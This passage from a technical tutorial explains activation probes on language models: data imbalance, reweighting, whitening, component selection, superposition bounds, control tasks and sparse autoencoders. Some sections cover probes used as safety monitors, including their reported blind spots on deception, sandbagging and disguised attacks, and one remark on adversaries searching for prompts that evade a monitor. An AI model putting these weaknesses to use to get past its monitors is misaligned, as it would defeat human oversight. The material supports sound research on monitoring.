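Sometimes the builder has only a handful of real examples of a combination. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers on 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than keeping the two classes equal, raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared.

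They also used GPT-4o mini to write new spam based on the real examples. A moderate amount of this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Generating ten or twenty times as many examples made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to learn GPT-4o mini's style.

The extra negatives helped little under a shift. When the email probes classified text messages, the larger negative set raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. A few hostile but harmless requests would help the company's probe separate harm from tone, but thousands more polite harmless ones would not.

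### What Google found with long prompts

Developers of production systems face the same choice between collecting more varied data and changing the probe. Kramár and colleagues wanted their probes to detect cyberattacks in prompts of up to a million tokens, but most of their training prompts were short. The table shows how often several probes missed attacks in long prompts and how often they flagged ordinary long prompts.

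| Probe | Long prompts in training? | Attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | no | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | no | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention, highest-scoring window of ten tokens | no | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, highest-scoring tokens | no | 0.0% | 43.97% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Training it on long prompts almost eliminated the missed attacks, but took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. Scoring short windows of the prompt and keeping the highest score was nearly as effective and needed only short training prompts. This method works because a harmful sentence keeps its high score however much code surrounds it, while averaging over the whole prompt dilutes that score. Using the highest-scoring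 individual tokens instead risks false alarms, since a very long prompt will nearly always contain a few suspicious ones.

This solution depends on knowing what has changed. Length is a change of format that pooling can be designed to handle, but no choice of pooling separates harm from tone. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. The probe they selected still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories.

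Retraining with different random seeds helped much less than changing the architecture. Choosing the best of 100 seeds by validation loss reduced the test loss by 0.003 in the median case, compared with 0.039 for replacing the averaged linear probe with the best architecture. The seed with the lowest test loss often did much better on the test data than the seed with the lowest validation loss.

Kramár and colleagues also used a language model for prompts where the probe's score was uncertain. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. This can catch a mistake only when the probe's score is uncertain, so it won't help when the probe reads a confounder and gives a confident score.

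### Reweighting the combinations that exist

Reweighting needs no new inputs. The builder gives every training example a weight that depends on its combination, and the probe then minimises

Σ w(S) p(S) L(S)

where L(S) is the average loss on combination S. Setting w(S) to 1/p(S) makes all combinations count equally. For this, the builder needs labels for the confounder as well as the target.

No weight can bring an absent combination into this sum, because its p(S) is zero, so reweighting gives the probe no information about it.

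Researchers developed two methods for rare combinations. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a network to reduce its loss on whichever combination has the highest loss at the time. Deep feature reweighting takes less compute because it keeps the network frozen and refits only the last layer, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples of each combination. The last layer is a linear classifier on activations, so refitting it amounts to retraining a linear probe.

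In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that refitting the last layer helped a lot when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Refitting had sometimes seemed to help even with equally unbalanced data. They first suspected that fresh data let the classifier find a better margin, but their experiments did not support this. One method that works without confounder labels gives more weight to examples the original network got wrong. These tend to come from rare combinations, so the method balances the data indirectly.

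Mahajan and colleagues tested group DRO with a combination missing from the training data. When the Waterbirds training data included all four combinations of bird and background, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst combination from 62.3% to 87.3%. When they removed one combination at a time, its accuracy on the worst combination averaged 42.3%, against 43.0% for ordinary training. It did better on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, reaching 67.8% with a combination removed, compared with 39.0% for ordinary training and 91.0% for group DRO on the full data. Balancing the remaining combinations can weaken a confounder, which sometimes helps on the missing combination, but the loss does not reward correct answers on that combination.

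Their own method, compositional risk minimization, fills the gap with an assumption. It trains a classifier to predict the whole combination, using a score that adds one term per concept and a constant for the combination. The classifier learns the terms for a missing combination from other combinations, and the method calculates the constant from the training examples. With one combination removed, the worst accuracy averaged 78.7% on Waterbirds and 81.8% on CelebA. Without the calculated constants, it fell to 55.7% and 58.9%. The gains may differ for a probe on frozen activations.

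The method only works for combinations within reach of the training data, and the company's polite harmful requests are not. But collecting a single new cell, such as polite harmful requests in English, would change this. The hostile harmless cell, for example, would then equal

(harmless, polite, English) + (harmful, hostile, English) − (harmful, polite, English)

and the other missing cells would come within reach in the same way. If the additive assumption holds, the company could train on one new cell and use the other three to test the result.

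### Why weights may do nothing

Even when a combination is present in the training data, reweighting it may not change the probe. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the effect of the weights faded once a network could classify all its training examples correctly. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) explains why this happens in linear models. When a linear probe can separate the data perfectly, training it with the logistic loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin probe. That direction depends on where the examples nearest the decision boundary lie, not on their weights.

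Reweighting examples is especially prone to losing its effect on probes, because a probe with thousands of weights can usually separate a few hundred examples. A penalty on large probe weights restores some of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that a loss that shrinks more slowly for confident correct answers does too. Discarding examples of the common combinations also works, but it leaves a smaller training set.

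When the data cannot be separated, the usual weights may be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that equalises the error rates of a common and a rare class, assuming a squared loss and normally distributed activations. If π is the rare class's share of the data, r = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight, and δ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, the weight should be

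r + (r − 1) δ/(2π − δ)

When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there are five examples per dimension, the rare class needs a weight of 7 to equalise the errors of the two classes, whereas the usual weight is 4. No weight equalises them if the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples is at least twice the rare class's share. For activations of 4,096 numbers and the same rare class, the builder would therefore need more than 10,240 examples for such a weight to exist.

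The retraining data need not be perfectly balanced. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the average accuracy over the four combinations of target and confounder for many training mixtures. Equal shares gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%. They also derived which combination to add next from how easily the activations separate the target and the confounder. This can reduce collection costs when some combinations are expensive.

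### Rescaling the activations

A probe may rely on a confounder only because the confounder moves the activation further than the target does. Whitening removes this advantage by rotating and rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Standardising each entry does not achieve this, because it leaves the correlations between entries in place. Whitening requires no confounder labels.

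Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) found in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that whitening raised a linear probe's accuracy on the worst combination in Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. The difference was not statistically significant on MultiNLI, where the confounder is the presence of negation words, which may not move the activations especially far.

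Their theorem also shows how the benefit disappears as a combination becomes rarer. It describes a target and a confounder that are equally noisy relative to their size. If ρ is their correlation and σ² the noise variance, the confounder's contribution to the whitened probe's score, relative to the target's, is

ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.02 when the confounder matches the target in 90% of the training examples and 0.20 when it matches in 99%. The theorem excludes a perfect match, but the formula approaches 1 as the match rate approaches 100%. At that limit, the probe would rely equally on both concepts and be undecided when only one was present. Whitening takes little enough compute to try on any failing probe, but it cannot replace the missing examples.

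### Restricting the probe to a few directions

Another way to keep a probe from using a confounder is to remove the directions that carry it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, did this with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. On the two harder ones, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 for reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 for deliberate underperformance.

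Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better set of components among the first 100. They started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play alone. The search stopped after about 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for underperformance. On target examples left out of the search, the AUROC rose by 0.22 and 0.23 respectively.

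The search shows that the role-play data can train a good probe once the right directions are known. The search is less useful as a remedy, because a builder with labelled target examples can train on them directly. Probes trained on target data in the same 100 components scored 0.936 and 0.869.

Finding the components without target labels is harder. Those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activation, so the probe had been relying on the wrong ones. Those with the most variance did not work well on the two harder datasets either. Yoo and Skapars had more success when they had a language model compare the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, describe the contrast in writing and rate how likely it was to carry over to other situations. The 19 components that twice received the highest rating raised the AUROC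 to 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on underperformance. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search on insider trading, and 25% on underperformance.

The method relies on the target and the confounder lying mostly in different components, and a perfect confounder can prevent this. In the two-concept example, the training activations are (0, 0) and (1, 2), so they vary only along the direction (1, 2). The only useful component mixes both concepts, and selecting components cannot separate them.

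The components can instead come from data designed for the purpose. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer the same questions in 16 roles: eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker), and the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each role and computed the principal components of the 16 averages. A probe receives only an activation's position along the first three components. They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a critic.

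On five deception and five sycophancy datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The characters fix the three directions in advance, so a confounder in the training data cannot add a new one. It can still affect the probe if it overlaps with those directions, and the probe misses any deception that looks different from the characters' behaviour. Both honest and deceptive answers come from characters, so role-play confounds the probe less than it would if a character were compared with the assistant.

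The evidence is still thin. The sycophancy test sets have only 22 to 40 examples each, and the datasets differ in many ways, so the results do not show how persona coordinates would perform on a withheld combination.

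## When no linear probe can read the concept

Balanced training data helps a probe that has learned a confounder, but it cannot help if no linear probe can separate the activations that contain a concept from those that don't. This can happen even if the network represents every concept linearly, giving each its own direction.

### How interference adds up

If an activation is a sum of concept directions a_j, each scaled by its strength z_j, a probe with weights b gives it the score

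b·y = Σ z_j (b·a_j)

plus the bias. The inner product b·a_j is the probe's response to concept j. In a probe for concept 1, the response to concept 1 is the signal and the responses to all the other concepts are interference. Training fixes these responses, and each input determines which of them enter the sum. A new combination therefore brings a new sum, which can land on the wrong side of a threshold that worked for every familiar one.

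A probe can cancel some of its interference. In the earlier network with two-number activations, "false" had the direction (1, 0) and "medical" had (0.8, 0.6). A probe with weights (1, −4/3) outputs 1 for "false" and 0 for "medical", although the two directions overlap. Garg and colleagues point out that two concepts' directions don't have to be perpendicular, as long as each concept's probe is perpendicular to the other concept's direction. They construct cases in which a working probe is almost perpendicular to its own concept's direction, so a low cosine between them doesn't show that the probe is bad.

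The third concept, "French", has the direction (0, 1), and the same weights give it a score of −4/3. A false statement in French then scores −1/3, which is lower than the score of 0 for a true statement that is neither French nor medical. In two dimensions, no weights except zero are perpendicular to both "medical" and "French". A probe can still work if the remaining interference never moves a score across the threshold, but sometimes no weights meet that condition.

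### Four concepts in three dimensions

Take a network with three-number activations and four concepts. Concepts 2, 3 and 4 lie along the three axes, and concept 1 points between them:

- a1 = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
- a2 = (1, 0, 0)
- a3 = (0, 1, 0)
- a4 = (0, 0, 1)

Every input contains exactly two concepts, each with strength 1, which gives six possible pairs. The builder wants a probe for concept 1 and has training data for four of the pairs. The table shows a probe with weights (3, 0, 0) and a threshold of 3.5.

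| Pair | Activation | In training? | Concept 1 present? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | (4/3, 1/3, 1/3) | yes | yes | 4, right |
| {2, 3} | (1, 1, 0) | yes | no | 3, right |
| {2, 4} | (1, 0, 1) | yes | no | 3, right |
| {3, 4} | (0, 1, 1) | yes | no | 0, right |
| {1, 3} | (1/3, 4/3, 1/3) | no | yes | 1, wrong |
| {1, 4} | (1/3, 1/3, 4/3) | no | yes | 1, wrong |

The probe's response is 3 to concept 2 but only 1 to concept 1. It gets {1, 2} right because the two responses add up to 4. Without concept 2, the response to concept 1 is far below the threshold.

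Unlike with the confounded probes of the earlier sections, better data would not lead to better weights here, because none exist. Every probe that classifies all four training pairs correctly gets both of the other pairs wrong. To see why, let w2, w3 and w4 be the probe's three weights, which are also its responses to concepts 2, 3 and 4. Its response to concept 1 is their average, w1 = (w2 + w3 + w4)/3. Let t be the threshold.

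1. The pair {1, 2} scores above t and {2, 3} scores below it, so w1 + w2 is greater than w2 + w3, and w1 is greater than w3. Comparing {1, 2} with {2, 4} shows that w1 is also greater than w4.
2. Since w1 is the average of three weights and two of them are below it, the third must be above it. So w2 is greater than w1.
3. The score of {1, 3} is w1 + w3. This is less than w2 + w3, the score of {2, 3}, which is below t. The probe therefore reports that concept 1 is absent.
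4. In the same way, the score of {1, 4} is less than that of {2, 4}, so the probe misses concept 1 there too.

Adding the two missing pairs to the training data doesn't help. The three activations with concept 1 average to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), and so do the other three. A linear probe's average score on a group is its score on the group's average activation, so any linear probe gives both groups the same average score. To get all six pairs right, a probe would have to score every activation in one group above the threshold and every activation in the other below it, which is impossible if the average scores are equal.

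The entries of each of the six activations add up to 2, so the activations lie in a plane, where they form the corners of a regular hexagon. Concept 1 is present at every other corner. A straight line can only split the corners into two groups of adjacent corners, so a linear probe gets at most four of the six pairs right.

Yet all six activations are different, so they still identify which pair is present. A linear probe can also read the other three concepts in this layer, even though it cannot read concept 1. The first entry is at least 1 when concept 2 is present and at most 1/3 when it is absent, and the same bounds hold for the second and third entries with concepts 3 and 4.

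A flat boundary in the space of concept strengths separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe how this boundary can bend when the network compresses more concepts into fewer dimensions. In their illustration, with three concepts in two dimensions, linear probes for two concepts fit the familiar pairs well but failed on the new pair, while the probe for the third was already poor on familiar pairs.

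### Sparse coding recovers all six pairs

Sparse coding builds an activation from the known directions using the smallest possible sum of absolute strengths. For a fair comparison, the directions must all have length 1. Concept 1's direction has length 0.58 (1/√3), so we stretch it to length 1, and the strength of concept 1 in each input becomes 0.58.

The activation of {1, 2} can then be built in two ways. Concepts 1 and 2 cost 0.58 + 1 = 1.58. Concepts 2, 3 and 4 cost 4/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2. To check every mixture of the two, let c be the strength given to concept 1. The other three concepts have to supply whatever is left of each entry, and the total cost is

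|c| + Σ |y_i − c/√3|

For {1, 2}, this quantity falls from 2 at c = 0 to 1.58 at c = 0.58 and then rises, so the minimum is the correct solution. For {2, 3}, it is 2 at c = 0 and rises in both directions, so sparse coding correctly leaves out concept 1. The remaining pairs work the same way, because swapping the axes turns each into one of these cases.

Without the stretching, both ways of building {1, 2} would have a total strength of 2, and the method could not distinguish them. Counting the active concepts instead of adding up their strengths would also leave a tie if strengths can be negative, because a large amount of concept 1 minus some of concept 4 produces the same activation as {2, 3}. Adding up the strengths rules out that solution because its total is 2.73.

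Sparse coding used no labelled pairs, so a pair missing from the training data is no harder for it than any other. But it had to be given the four directions, which nobody knows in a real network, and it works only if those directions meet certain conditions.

### How many dimensions linear access needs

In the example, one concept has a badly placed direction, but a network might be able to arrange its directions better. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed when both the directions and the probes can be chosen. At most k of the m concepts are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. For every such input, each probe must return the strength of its concept with an error smaller than a tolerance ε.

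| Method of reading | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary; k² log m are enough |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. It relies on the same minimisation of summed strengths as the example. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already used compressed sensing to bound how many concepts a layer could store. Garg and colleagues added the linear bounds, which show that the number of dimensions needed grows almost with the square of k but only with the logarithm of m. Even with linear probes, a layer can therefore hold exponentially many concepts, provided that few are active together.

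To show that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues choose directions at random and use each one as its own probe. In a high-dimensional space, random directions are nearly perpendicular. If every overlap between directions is smaller than ε/k, k active concepts cause total interference below ε. Keeping every overlap below μ takes about (log m)/μ² dimensions, so setting μ = ε/k gives (k² log m)/ε².

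The proof that almost as many are necessary also covers probes that differ from the directions. It puts the response of every probe to every concept into a table with m rows and m columns. The table's rank, which is the number of independent rows, cannot exceed the number of dimensions d. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each probe must read its own concept correctly when that concept is alone, so the entries on the diagonal are close to 1.
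2. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too low, every group of about m/(4k) concepts therefore contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, turns this into a count of interfering pairs. There are so many that at least one probe suffers interference from 2k different concepts.
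4. At least k of these push the probe's score in the same direction. An input with exactly those k concepts gives an error larger than ε.

The last step of the proof constructs a combination on which the probe fails. That combination need not be common, so it may well be missing from the training and validation data.

### Bias terms and activation functions

Garg and colleagues show that giving the probe a threshold and an activation function, such as the logistic, doesn't change the result much. They first consider concepts that are either present or absent, and require only that each probe score above its threshold exactly when its concept is present. The number of dimensions needed still grows as (k²/log k) log(m/k), a result they state for k below the square root of m.

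Adding a bias and any increasing activation function to a linear probe doesn't change which of two inputs scores higher. So if the probe separates the inputs after the function is applied, some threshold separates them before it. For the same reason, replacing the logistic function with another increasing one cannot improve a probe's AUROC.

The argument applies to a single readout followed by a function, but not to a network with a hidden layer. In the four-concept example, three hidden units are enough to detect concept 1. Each takes one entry of the activation, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. Their outputs add up to 1/3 when concept 1 is present and 0 when it is absent, so a threshold of 1/6 classifies all six pairs correctly.

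### What the formulas give for a million concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply the formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. They get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear reading and 20,000 for linear reading, and note that a typical activation has 4,096. This does not establish that language models cannot give linear access to their concepts, because the calculation sets the unknown constants to one. The table repeats the calculation and adds a case with ten active concepts.

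| Formula, with all constants set to one | 10 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| k log(m/k) | 115 | 920 |
| (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| k² log m | 1,400 | 138,000 |

When ten concepts are active, 4,096 exceeds all three numbers. Nobody knows how many concepts are active in an ordinary text, and the answer depends on what counts as a concept.

The constants can matter a great deal. Garg and colleagues' proof gives explicit constants for the random construction. With 100 active concepts and a tolerance of 0.5, it requires more than 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than one per concept. The lower bound also holds only if the tolerance exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√m. For a million concepts with 100 active, that threshold is about 2.2, but the strengths are never larger than 1. Shi and colleagues state the bound only for k up to the order of log m, and the natural logarithm of a million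 is about 14. The figure of 20,000 therefore illustrates how fast the requirement grows with k, but should not be read as a minimum for any actual model.

### Typical and worst combinations

The linear bounds are also strict because they require every probe to work on every combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) relaxes this requirement. If the directions are random and one combination is fixed in advance, about k log m dimensions are enough to read it linearly with high probability. The k interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows with √k instead of k.

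Vompa's formula has explicit constants. Without noise, the number of dimensions that is enough is

(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the chance of failure. For a million concepts with 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,300. Most of that pays for a million probes working at the same time. A builder with a single probe can replace m with 1, which gives about 4,200, close to the size of a real activation. With ten active concepts, a single probe needs about 420.

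For someone building a probe, this is more encouraging than the worst-case bounds, since most new combinations may cause no trouble. But someone who tries many prompts to evade a monitor is searching for the exceptions, and the guarantee for a combination fixed in advance doesn't cover one chosen after seeing how the probe behaves.

The directions in a trained network can depend on which features occur together, so they are not random either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. When the compressed layer was very small, or when training penalised large weights, the autoencoders gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together. The resulting interference between words was useful, because "December" helped to reconstruct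 "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues note that this interference is less well aligned with the signal when the correlations in the test data differ from those in training.

Vompa's example of such a case is "Christmas in July". A probe for Christmas that has learned to rely partly on December loses that signal in a text about July. The probe may only need training examples of Christmas in other months, or it may be that no linear probe can read the concept. The builder has to find out which problem it is.

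### Telling the two causes apart

A linear probe can score 100% in validation and fail on a new combination of concepts either because its training data lacked that combination or because no linear probe can read the concept. To distinguish these causes, one can train a linear probe on every combination of the listed concepts, weighting the combinations equally, and measure its errors on fresh examples of each. If errors remain, the next step is to train a nonlinear probe on the same data.

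| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| works on every combination | not needed | combinations were missing from training |
| still fails on some | works, and passes the checks below | this layer gives no linear access to the concept |
| still fails on some | also fails | the layer lacks the information, or the data or probe are inadequate |

Jayabahu's secret bit belongs in the first row and the four-concept example in the second.

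The errors must be measured on fresh examples, because a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of 4,097 activations unless they happen to lie in a special position. A perfect fit to 2,000 training examples is therefore no evidence of linear access. Errors on fresh examples may also come from having too few training examples, so the builder should check whether the error rate falls as the training set grows.

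The order of the two steps also matters, because a nonlinear probe can learn a confounder too, as Wang and colleagues' small neural networks seem to have done. A nonlinear probe trained on the example's four pairs could make the same kind of mistake. The first of its three hidden units is enough to classify all four correctly, but a probe that uses only that unit misses {1, 3} and {1, 4}.

If the linear probe fails and the nonlinear one succeeds, the concept may not have a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that networks represent all concepts as directions from the weaker claim that they represent some of them this way, and lists counterexamples to the stronger claim. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether or not the concept has a single direction, the builder can use a nonlinear probe,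 try sparse coding, or look for another layer where a linear probe works.

When both probes fail, the layer may lack the information. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three concepts point in directions 120° apart in a plane. If all three are equally strong, they add up to zero, which is also the activation for an input with none of them, so no probe can tell the two inputs apart. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports a likely case of lost information in the image model DINOv3. Linear probes became much less accurate on the benchmark's most intense examples, and replacing them with a two-layer network or a small transformer did not remove the problem. A still more flexible probe might have succeeded.

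### Why a nonlinear probe needs a control task

A nonlinear probe can succeed because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, which they called selectivity. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

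| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but over 20 points better at memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not help. A much smaller hidden layer and a suitable penalty on large weights both helped.

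The control labels should follow whatever structure the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning, where position alone partly predicts the label. One of its control tasks therefore gives each position a random label. For compositional shift, the natural choice is to give each combination a random label.

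There are 20 ways to label three of the example's six pairs as positive and three as negative. A linear probe can fit only the six in which the positive corners of the hexagon are next to each other, while a nonlinear probe with enough hidden units can fit all 20. If the nonlinear probe is trained on all six pairs, a perfect score shows only that the six activations differ. To show that it has learned something about concept 1, it has to correctly label a pair that was left out of training, because memorising the label of one pair doesn't help with another. Failing that test is less informative, because the probe may have learned the wrong rule from too few pairs.

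A control task can change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes with one hidden layer to read the answers to 12 simple word tasks from the activations of six language models. For the colour of an object, the correct answer was among the probes' top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But the control probes, trained on shuffled answers, reached 88% to 99%, because there are so few common colours that guessing them all nearly always works. For the first letter of a word, the control supported the original result. On one Gemma model, the probe reached 91% and its control 35%, while the model's own output layer, applied to the same kind of activation, found the letter 8% of the time.

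That last comparison does not show that no linear probe could read the first letter. The output layer was never trained to read first letters from intermediate activations, and a linear probe trained to do so might have succeeded. The same caution applies to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which calculates its "probe gap" by subtracting the output layer's accuracy from that of a nonlinear probe. A builder would do better to compare the nonlinear probe with a linear one trained on the same examples.

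### What selectivity can miss

A probe can have low selectivity without having memorised its answers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks rely on the assumption that the activations contain no information about the random labels. But the labels depend on the word, and the activations usually reveal the word, so a method that is good at extracting information can do well on the control task too. The paper's probing method scored 74% on it, although other tests had suggested that the method itself learned very little.

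High selectivity can also mislead when the training data are confounded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the activations encode the target property. But a linear probe that reads only the tone of a request would score perfectly on the company's original data and poorly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though it had learned nothing about harm. Control tasks detect memorisation, but only testing on new combinations of tone and harm can expose the confounder.

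Another check is to apply the same probe to a network that has not learned the task. A probe that does equally well on an untrained network is probably solving the task itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that flexible nonlinear maps gave almost perfect results throughout a network's training, while the results of linear maps followed the network's own performance more closely. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes did better than the network they were applied to.

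A more principled approach is to restrict the type of nonlinear probe in advance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that this choice should not depend on the coordinates used to describe the activations. The same set of possible probes should be available after we rotate, stretch or shift the activations. Polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement, so a builder can start with a linear probe, add products of two activation entries, then products of three, and stop when the errors disappear.

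In the four-concept example, the earlier argument also rules out every quadratic probe, because the averages of products of two entries, like those of the entries themselves, are the same with and without concept 1. The product of all three entries separates the six pairs perfectly, since it is 4/27 when concept 1 is present and 0 when it is absent. A builder who tried only a quadratic probe would wrongly conclude that the information was missing. But activations of 4,096 numbers have more than 11 billion products of three different entries, so a builder would first have to reduce the activations to a few dimensions, which risks discarding the concept.

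## Whether sparse features hold up under new combinations

Sparse coding solved the four-concept example because it started with the right directions. In a real network, the probe's builder has to learn these directions from unlabelled activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Most of the evidence so far is against the hope that a probe built on SAE features will cope better with new combinations than one built on raw activations.

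### Why features learned without labels might help

The company's probe learns tone because its training labels always match tone. An SAE is trained without those labels, usually on far more varied text, which will include polite threats and rude but harmless questions. If the SAE learns separate features for harm and hostility, the builder can train a probe on its features, check which ones the probe uses and remove the hostility feature.

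*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provides some support for this. It examines CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. On test sentences with wrong labels, a classifier that used only this feature did better than logistic regression on the activations. Over the whole test set, the two were about equally accurate.

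Unlabelled data contain correlations too. SAE training favours explanations with few active features, so when two concepts often occur together, it can favour a single feature for the pair over two separate ones. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem called feature absorption in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. For example, a feature that should stand for "words starting with S" may narrow to "short words starting with S". The reconstruction stays accurate, but the general concept no longer has its own feature.

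### One pass or many steps

Write D for the dictionary, with one direction per column, and h for the list of feature strengths. Sparse coding finds the strengths for an activation y by minimising

½‖y − Dh‖² + λ Σ |h_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by λ, is the sum of absolute strengths, as in the four-concept example. The problem is convex, and under mild conditions on D it has a single solution.

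A standard method for solving it is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. The largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, written L, sets a safe step size. The algorithm starts with h and a helper vector v at zero, and a counter s at 1.

1. Compute the reconstruction error y − Dv and adjust the strengths to reduce it: u = v + Dᵀ(y − Dv)/L.
2. Move every entry of u towards zero by λ/L, stopping at zero. The result is the new h.
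3. Compute s′ = (1 + √(1 + 4s²))/2. Set v = h + ((s − 1)/s′)(h − previous h), which carries on a little way in the direction of the last change. Then replace s with s′.
4. Repeat until h stops changing.

Step 2 produces the exact zeros that make the answer sparse, and step 3 speeds up convergence.

The invented network with "false" at (1, 0), "French" at (0, 1) and "medical" at (0.8, 0.6) shows the algorithm at work. For this dictionary L is 2. A true medical statement in French has the activation (0.8, 1.6), and the obvious probe for "false" gave it a misleading score of 0.8. With λ = 0.1, FISTA gives these strengths:

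| | False | French | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After two rounds | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| At convergence | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| True strengths | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first round still gives "false" some strength because it overlaps with "medical". Later rounds reduce that strength to zero because "French" and "medical" already account for the activation. The penalty makes the final strengths slightly too small.

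An SAE replaces the loop with one calculation:

h = σ(E(y − c) + b)

Training sets the encoder matrix E and the constants c and b. The function σ depends on the type of SAE. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, JumpReLU also zeroes values below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. Machine-learning researchers call using a trained encoder amortised inference, because the encoder is trained once and reused for every input, while FISTA solves the optimisation problem again each time. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's output and the solution of the optimisation problem.

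With ReLU or JumpReLU, each feature switches on when a weighted sum passes a cutoff, as a linear probe does. In the four-concept example, such a feature can therefore get at most four of the six pairs right for concept 1. A classifier that combines several features can do better, as the network with three hidden units does. TopK can also do better, because it compares the features with one another. The inner product of concept 1's direction with any of the six activations is 2/3. For the other three concepts, it is 4/3 or 1 when the concept is present and at most 1/3 when it is absent, so keeping the two largest values always identifies the correct pair.

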